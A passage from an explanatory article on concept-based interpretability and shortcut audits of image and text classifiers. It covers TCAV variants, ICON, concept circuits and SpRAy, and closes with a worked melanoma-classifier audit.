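- the contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output;
- the contributions of all the concepts should add up to the total change in the output;
- replacing an absent concept's vector with one typical of its presence should leave the output unchanged.

The last requirement is in tension with the first, because a concept that contributes to the output when present will usually change the output when switched on. The result of training therefore has to be a compromise between the two.

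To test the result, Rountree and colleagues compare groups of inputs that differ by one concept, such as "climb" instead of "dive" for a simulated aircraft. They swap the concept vectors between the groups a few at a time and record how much each contributes to the change in output. They count only concepts whose labels stayed the same. Absent concepts should contribute almost nothing.

| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without causal training | Earlier wrapper (CW-Net) |
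|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control, 2 of 4 concepts present | 94.5% | 88.1% | 50.0% |
| Car racing, 1 of 3 concepts present | 89.8% | 87.5% | 33.1% |

The figures are the share of the effect carried by concepts that were present. The earlier wrapper's share was no higher than if the effect had been spread evenly over all the concepts, although it recognised the aircraft concepts with 91% and 98% accuracy. Tests with label errors also showed that accurate concept recognition does not guarantee a high share. In a separate set of runs, making 10% of the aircraft labels wrong reduced CCW-Net's share from 97.3% to 71.6% but barely changed its concept accuracy.

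Most of the improvement over the earlier wrapper came from the architecture. The causal training added 6.4 percentage points on the aircraft and 2.3 on the cars. On car racing, CCW-Net imitated the original driver less accurately than the earlier wrapper did, with an error of 0.0419 compared with 0.0015, though both could complete the track.

On bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes, the architecture alone gave a share of 91.3%, compared with 41.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model, which also predicts concepts first and computes its output from them. This comparison is less convincing because the test sets each concept to "absent" and measures the change, and training has already pushed the vectors of absent concepts in CCW-Net close to zero, so there is little left to remove. It is also not always a fault for an absent concept to affect the output, since the lack of a crest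 can be good evidence about a bird's species.

Rountree and colleagues limit their claims to the path from concept vectors to output. An auditor would still have to check the path from the photograph to the vectors. If the vector for "surgical ink" also responded to purple lesions, CCW-Net would attribute to ink an effect of the lesion's colour. Adding ink to a photograph and measuring the change would help expose this error. The wrapper is also a new model, so its explanations may not hold for the final layers it replaced.

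### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models by the three levels of computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder": association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one level does not justify a claim at the next. Their example is a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the analyst may conclude that the layer contains information about refusal, but not that it causes the refusal. If changing the activations leads to more refusals, the analyst may conclude that this intervention increases refusals on the prompts tested. The analyst needs counterfactual evidence to claim that, with different activations, the model would have refused a particular prompt that it had complied with.

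The same distinctions apply to surgical ink:

| Claim | Level | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with ink get higher melanoma scores | Association | Scores for pictures with and without ink |
| An analyst can detect ink from the activations | Association | An accurate linear classifier on new pictures |
| Adding ink raises the score on average | Intervention | Scores after adding ink to a sample of pictures and removing it |
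| Without ink, the classifier would have cleared this lesion | Counterfactual | The same picture with nothing but the ink removed |
| Ink affects this score only through certain units | Counterfactual, with alternatives excluded | Tests that block those units and look for other routes |

The last claim is the hardest to support. Joshi and colleagues stress that if changing some units changes the output, those units are sufficient to change it. Other units might do the same, so the experiment doesn't show that the first set is necessary or that it is the only mechanism.

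TCAV does not fit neatly into one row, because it combines a small intervention on activations with a vector learned from selected images. A high TCAV score supports a claim about ink only if the analyst also shows that the vector represents ink. Measuring a causal concept effect does not require that step, because the analyst changes the ink itself.

Researchers often word their findings more strongly than the evidence allows. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claims at a higher level than the method supported. They inferred each claim's level from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and caution that this wording may only reflect the field's conventions.

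Counterfactual claims also depend on how well we can know the alternative. A coloured bar is easy to redraw, but ink in a photograph of a real lesion hides the skin beneath it. A claim about what the classifier would have decided for that patient without the ink therefore depends on how accurately the edit restores the skin.

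## Audits that pair concept scores with other methods

Auditors of real models can rarely edit a concept exactly, so several research groups have checked concept scores against other kinds of evidence. Some tested the model's behaviour on specially written inputs or retrained it on balanced data, while others examined individual predictions or the network's internal connections.

### Challenge sets

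Classifiers that detect abusive posts can learn to treat any negative emotion as abuse. This may harm the people they are meant to protect, because someone describing discrimination they have faced may use the same words as an abuser. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) study three public classifiers, which they name Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval after their training data.

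The concept was the description of a protected group in negative emotional terms. To get examples, the researchers filled the template "[group] are [emotion word]" with groups such as immigrants and disabled people and with words for disgust and anger. Random tweets served as the contrast. They calculated the usual TCAV score and a magnitude score, which takes the size of the derivatives into account:

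magnitude = (sum of all positive S(x)) / (number of inputs)

For the behavioural test, the researchers used 280 sentences from HateCheck, a collection for testing hate-speech detectors. Half are hateful, such as "[group] are disgusting", and half object to hate, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". They averaged each classifier's accuracy over all decision thresholds and subtracted this average from 1. A classifier that separated the two halves perfectly at every threshold would get 0. A classifier that gave both halves the same scores would be right half the time at any threshold, so it would get 0.50.

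| Classifier | TCAV score | Magnitude score | Magnitude for random concepts | Challenge-set score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Jigsaw | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| TweetEval | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Jigsaw and TweetEval have the same TCAV score, but TweetEval's magnitude score is almost four times as high. Results on the challenge set support this difference, since TweetEval did no better than a classifier that ignores context.

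Jigsaw has a low magnitude score, but its challenge-set score of 0.40 is poor, so the low magnitude score does not mean that it handles negative emotion well. All three classifiers had trouble with sentences that object to hate. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend their metrics only for comparing classifiers and warn against reading them as absolute scores. They add that a classifier may still have flaws when the metrics reveal none.

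Comparisons can also mislead, because the magnitude score depends on the scale of a classifier's raw outputs. Doubling every raw output would double the score without changing any decision at the usual threshold of 0.5.

A second experiment used the template "They are [emotion word]". This removed the names of protected groups, which the concept vector could have picked up instead of the emotion. TweetEval again had the highest magnitude scores, from 0.11 to 0.20 across disgust, anger, sadness and fear. But the magnitude scores put the other two classifiers in the wrong order. Civil Comments had a lower magnitude score than Jigsaw for all four emotions, yet did worse on the challenge set for each. For anger, Civil Comments had a challenge-set score of 0.35, almost the same as TweetEval's 0.36, although their magnitude scores were 0.02 and 0.17.

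Nejadgholi and colleagues prefer the concept-based method because it does not require a hand-made challenge set. Their results are still a reason to write one, and it need not take much work. They made 80 test sentences for each emotion by combining ten template sentences with eight groups of people.

### Retraining on balanced data

Rane and colleagues applied ICON, their method for dividing a layer's variance among concepts and the outcome, to two networks that analyse brain scans. The first predicts whether someone is a binge drinker. Earlier research had done this with adolescents, and the researchers tested whether it also worked for middle-aged and older people in UK Biobank, a large health database. The network was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

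ICON assigned more of the variation in the network's output to sex than to any other concept. Once ICON accounted for sex, binge drinking explained almost nothing. A linear probe also ranked sex highly, but it gave substantial scores to binge drinking and several health-related concepts too, so its scores could not show whether the network had found a real sign of drinking in the brain.

A rough calculation shows that sex alone could explain the network's accuracy. Its correlation with binge drinking in this sample was about 0.23. If both sexes and both outcomes were equally common, guessing from sex alone would be right 61.5% of the time ((1 + 0.23) / 2), slightly more often than the network.

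Rane and colleagues then trained a new network on participants of similar ages among whom sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy was 53.3%, so about two thirds of the first network's advantage over guessing had disappeared. If the first network had detected a sign of drinking unrelated to sex, the new one should have been able to detect it too.

This is good evidence that the original data contained a shortcut related to sex, but weaker evidence about what the original network used, because retraining produces a different network. Balancing the sexes also balances whatever differs between them, such as average head size, so the shortcut could be one of those differences. Testing the original network on men and women separately would help, because a network that relied on sex alone could not distinguish drinkers from non-drinkers within either group.

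### Statistical checks

The second network estimates a person's age from a brain scan. Researchers hope that a brain that looks older than its owner is a sign of disease, but the estimate would be misleading if the network relied on scanner settings or social circumstances. The network's average error was 2.9 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its predictions to actual age and at most 0.4% to any other concept. The probe ranked many concepts highly, with employment status the highest after age.

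To settle the disagreement, Rane and colleagues ran two checks on the five concepts that each method ranked highest after age, which made eight distinct concepts in all. For the first check, they drew two groups of people with the same age distribution for each concept. In one group, the concept kept its natural correlation with age. In the other, they removed the correlation by balancing the concept within each two-year age band. If the network used income as a stand-in for age, for example, its error should be larger in the balanced group.

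The second check was a conditional independence test. The researchers predicted the network's output and the concept being tested from age and the other seven concepts, then tested whether the two sets of prediction errors were correlated. A correlation would mean the output is related to the concept in a way that age and the other concepts do not explain. The researchers counted a result as significant only if the p-value was below about 0.006 for all five versions of the network.

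| Concept | ICON rank | Probe rank | Change in error (years) | Largest p-value in the independence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment status | – | 1 | not possible | 0.15 |
| Sex | – | 2 | −0.002 | 0.44 |
| Reaction time | 2 | 3 | +0.010 | below 0.001 |
| Household income | – | 4 | +0.024 | 0.011 |
| Blood pressure | 5 | 5 | +0.038 | 0.0065 |
| Scan date | 1 | – | not possible | below 0.001 |
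| Alcohol use | 3 | – | −0.031 | below 0.001 |
| Scanner table position | 4 | – | −0.069 | 0.48 |

Neither check supported employment status, sex or household income, the three concepts that only the probe ranked highly. Only one check could be run on employment status, because the youngest age bands contained no retired people to balance against the others. The three concepts with significant results were ICON's top three.

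The case against the probe is stronger for sex than for income, which narrowly missed a strict threshold. Blood pressure missed it by even less. The first check also appears too insensitive to detect small effects, because it found no significant change for any concept, including reaction time and alcohol use, for which the independence test gave clear results.

A significant result does not show that the network is doing anything wrong. If alcohol changes the brain, a network that uses only brain tissue will give different estimates for drinkers and non-drinkers of the same age. Brain-age researchers hope to detect this sort of difference.

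### Explanations of single predictions

A hospital that discovers a shortcut will want to know which patients it affected. The size-based measure that Schrouff and colleagues tested on coloured bars can answer this for one image at a time. It joins TCAV to a local method called integrated gradients. For one image, the joint score is

(distance from the baseline along the concept vector) × (average derivative along the vector on the way)

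The global score is the average of these numbers, so an analyst can compare an image directly with the rest of its class.

Schrouff and colleagues used the measure to examine the basketball class of an image network. TCAV gave the maximum score of 1.0 to the ball, the jersey, the floor and the hoop, and high scores to perceived race (0.91) and perceived gender (0.85). The joint score ranked the ball first and the hoop second, but it did not distinguish race and gender from vectors trained on shuffled labels. The network also recognised basketball in a few hand-picked pictures of people with minority attributes. The researchers stress that this does not prove the network is unbiased, and so few pictures could not show whether its success rate is somewhat lower for one group.

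They also tested whether the explanations helped people by asking 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a network would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those with global explanations and 82% for those with both global and local ones.

Some of that gain may have little to do with understanding the network, because participants could guess the answer from the size of the scores. The local scores come from the network's response to the same picture, and in one published example that the network did not classify as a zebra, every concept scored zero. Some participants apparently considered this, since they wondered whether zero scores reliably meant that the network had not classified the picture as a zebra.

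*CAVLI* (Shukla, Bharati and Turk, 2023) also combines two methods, concept vectors and the older local method LIME. It hides random patches of an image and records how this changes the class score, as in LIME, and the derivative along a concept vector. From these changes, it estimates how much each patch contributes to the class score and to the derivative. The final score is the correlation between the two sets of contributions, multiplied by the derivative for the whole image. The idea is that a zebra prediction depends on stripes if the patches that matter for "zebra" are also the ones the network associates with "striped".

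Multiplying the correlation by the derivative can give a misleading score. If the correlation is −0.5 and the derivative is −0.4, the score is +0.2, which looks like dependence on the concept even though both values are negative.

Shukla and colleagues compared their scores with TCAV's for three networks and took the similarity as support for their method. For zebras, however, "grassland" had a higher average score than "stripes" in two of the networks (0.26 against 0.17 and 0.26 against 0.23), whereas TCAV ranked stripes first in all three. They also trained a smile classifier on faces in which women smiled more often than men. The average score was 0.013 for smiling women and 0.004 to 0.007 for the other groups. The higher score for smiling women fits the bias in the data, but the differences are tiny and have no measure of uncertainty. Comparing locations also separates a smile from a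 person's sex poorly, because the same parts of a face can show both.

Concept relevance propagation, which Delzer and Bender credit to Achtibat and colleagues (2023), produces a heat map for one concept, such as a watermark, without using concept vectors. It builds on a method that passes the class score backwards through the network and divides it at each layer according to how much each unit contributed. If a unit holds 0.8 of the score and two earlier units contributed to it in a ratio of 3 to 1, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. To limit the heat map to one concept, concept relevance propagation passes the score only through chosen channels, which are groups of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the image.

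This avoids confounded concept examples, but someone still has to decide what a channel represents. If a "watermark" channel also responds to white borders, its map will combine the two.

Delzer and Bender also used ordinary heat maps to examine a smile classifier. They had trained it on photographs whose watermark was usually bolder when the person was smiling. The maps highlighted the watermark, and for some photographs the classifier seemed to make no use of the mouth. But the researchers caution that some maps will look sensible even if a model relies on a shortcut, because not every image contains the shortcut.

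### Concept circuits

Heat maps show where a concept matters but not how the network combines it with others. A newer approach traces connections between concepts through a vision transformer, an image network that processes a picture as patches. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) does this with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, the transcoder learns a long list of features without concept labels, and it uses features from earlier layers to reproduce the calculations of later ones. An analyst names each feature by looking at the images that activate it most.

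The transcoder's weights show how strongly one feature feeds into another. Some of these connections link unrelated features that are rarely active together, so to build a global circuit, Chen and colleagues multiply each weight by how often both features are active. For a single image, they calculate a separate circuit from the features active in it and how strongly each one affects the next.

They tested the global circuits by fixing the ten most important features for a class at their average values. Across 50 classes, the accuracy of CLIP, a widely used image network, fell from 0.60 to 0.22. Fixing randomly chosen features did not reduce it. When they chose the ten features by connection weight alone, ignoring how often features were active together, CLIP's accuracy fell only to 0.48. Another network, DINO, had a smaller drop than CLIP in the main test, from 0.76 to 0.62.

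Researchers can also use the circuits to find possible shortcuts that nobody has listed. Chen and colleagues looked for features that were strongly connected to a class but rarely active in pictures of it. They found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, both of which earlier research had identified by other methods.

This rule can mistake a shortcut for a legitimate cause, because it treats any feature with a strong connection as a cause if the feature is often active in pictures of the class. If nearly every melanoma photograph contained a ruler, for example, the rule would classify the ruler as a cause. The researchers combined three image collections, which reduces this risk only if the shortcut is less common in at least one of them.

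They also tried to remove a shortcut. In a set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and a classifier built on CLIP recognised only 48% of the waterbirds shown on land. The researchers compared the circuits for pictures with water and land backgrounds and held fixed the features that appeared in only one of them. This raised accuracy on waterbirds on land to 71% but lowered accuracy on landbirds on land from 98% to 95%. Holding the same number of randomly chosen active features fixed lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land to 22%, so the choice of features mattered. However, the researchers already knew that the background was the problem, and they acknowledge that their global circuits do not fully capture causal relations.

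### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

Most of these successes involve a concept that someone had thought to test. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* examined the harder case, in which the user does not know what the shortcut is. Concept scores failed in this case, and so did maps of important input features and rankings of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. Shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background, were especially difficult to detect. The feature maps also raised false alarms about models that did not use a shortcut. These failures are a problem for an auditor who hopes to use feature maps to make up for an incomplete list of concepts.

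*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some types of explanation may detect unknown shortcuts. It also proposes a common scale for comparing different types on the same task.

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender published a test of SpRAy, a method that sorts heat maps into clusters. If a model recognises some smiles by the mouth and others by a watermark, the maps should form two groups, and a person looking at them should notice the watermark. The researchers used nine versions of five datasets. Most had only 1,000 images and a very strong shortcut, so the rarest combination of class and shortcut might appear in just ten images.

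SpRAy worked almost perfectly when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background, but on four of the nine versions it did not produce a complete set of usable labels. In one version of the smile data, only 20% of the 30 images it put into a rare group belonged there. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the clusters by hand.

The clustering sometimes grouped faces by background colour instead of sex, and microscope images by a black bar instead of the colour cast of the hospital's equipment. These features may have been real shortcuts that arose by accident, but there were no labels to check this against.

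The researchers also knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have found the same clusters. Their results are discouraging for small datasets with few exceptions to the shortcut, though SpRAy might do better with more images.

### When two methods agree

Agreement between two methods is weak evidence if both depend on the same confounded examples. In the earlier two-activation network, the "red" vector from the 60/40 bars is (0.196, 0.981) before rounding. TCAV gives "red" a score of 1.0 for horizontal bars, even though the class score depends only on orientation.

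Suppose an auditor wants to confirm this with the joint score that Schrouff and colleagues propose. A red horizontal bar has activations (1, 1). From a baseline of (0, 0), the distance moved along the vector is 0.196 + 0.981 = 1.177, and the derivative is 0.196 throughout, so the joint score is 1.177 × 0.196 ≈ 0.23. Repainting the bar would not change the output, but this score makes red seem to matter. The two methods agree because they use the same tilted vector.

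Suppose each of two methods wrongly marks 30% of unused concepts as important. If their errors are independent, both will mark the same 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of these concepts. If both errors come from the same vector, that figure can be as high as 30%, in which case the second method adds nothing.

This affects some of the evidence above. The scores of Shukla and colleagues resemble TCAV scores partly because both use the same derivative. ICON and the independence test for brain age share no concept vector, but both use data from the same participants and control for age and other listed concepts. If people scanned later were in poorer health and nobody had recorded this, both methods could attribute an effect of health to the scan date.

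A second method is more useful if it would probably give a different result when the first is wrong. The challenge set for abusive language met this condition because its new sentences used the same negative words in both classes. Retraining on sex-balanced data also met it, because accuracy could have stayed at 60%.

### A worked audit

A hypothetical audit of a melanoma classifier shows how the methods can be combined. The auditor has 1,000 photographs, 200 of melanomas and 800 of harmless lesions.

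The auditor begins by listing concepts, including ones that should not matter, such as objects that correlate with the diagnosis. In the public skin-lesion collection that Rane and colleagues used, for example, rulers are more common in pictures of melanomas. The auditor may find other concepts in a concept circuit or a set of clustered heat maps. In this audit, the list includes rulers and surgical ink. Each appears in 100 of the melanoma photographs and 100 of the harmless ones, and the two appear together in 80 photographs of each kind.

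Next, the auditor scores the concepts, first separately and then together. The classifier's average melanoma scores are:

| | With ruler | Without ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Harmless | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Within each of these four groups, photographs with and without ink have the same average score. When scored separately, both concepts look important, with conditional differences of 0.29 for rulers and 0.26 for ink. A regression on rulers, ink and diagnosis gives rulers a weight of 0.10 and ink a weight of 0. Ink seemed to matter because it accompanies both melanomas and rulers.

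The auditor then looks at individual cases, such as harmless lesions that the classifier flagged in photographs with a ruler and melanomas that it missed in photographs without one. A ruler usually lies beside the lesion, so a heat map can separate the two. In many of the flagged photographs, the map highlights the ruler, but in some it highlights the edge of an unusually large lesion. Doctors may be more likely to measure large lesions, and nobody has labelled size, so some of the weight of 0.10 could be due to lesion size.

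To measure the rulers' own effect, the auditor erases them and fills the gaps with artificial skin. Because editing might affect the classifier, the auditor also erases and refills a strip of bare skin of the same size in each photograph. Erasing the ruler lowers the score by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.01 for bare skin, so the ruler's own effect is about 0.06. The remaining 0.04 probably comes from lesion size or another unlisted concept. The auditor also adds ink to clean photographs, in case the regression missed a real effect, and finds no change.

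The last step is to test the classifier on rebalanced data, because ordinary test images contain the same shortcut as the training images. One classifier that Delzer and Bender trained was right on 97.5% of such images but only 51.1% of balanced ones. For this test, the auditor selects 100 photographs for each combination of diagnosis and ruler presence. The audited classifier detects 90 of the melanomas with a ruler and 78 of those without.

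The developers then retrain the classifier on data in which rulers are equally common in both diagnoses. The new version detects 87 of the melanomas without a ruler, and erasing a ruler now lowers its score by no more than erasing bare skin does.

Before running these tests, the auditor should have written down which results would overturn each conclusion:

- The classifier does not rely on rulers if erasing a ruler changes its score no more than erasing bare skin does.
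- The correlation between rulers and melanoma in the training data is not the source of the problem if the effect stays near 0.06 after retraining on balanced data.
- The classifier does use ink if adding it raises or lowers the scores of any group of patients, even if the average over all patients stays the same.
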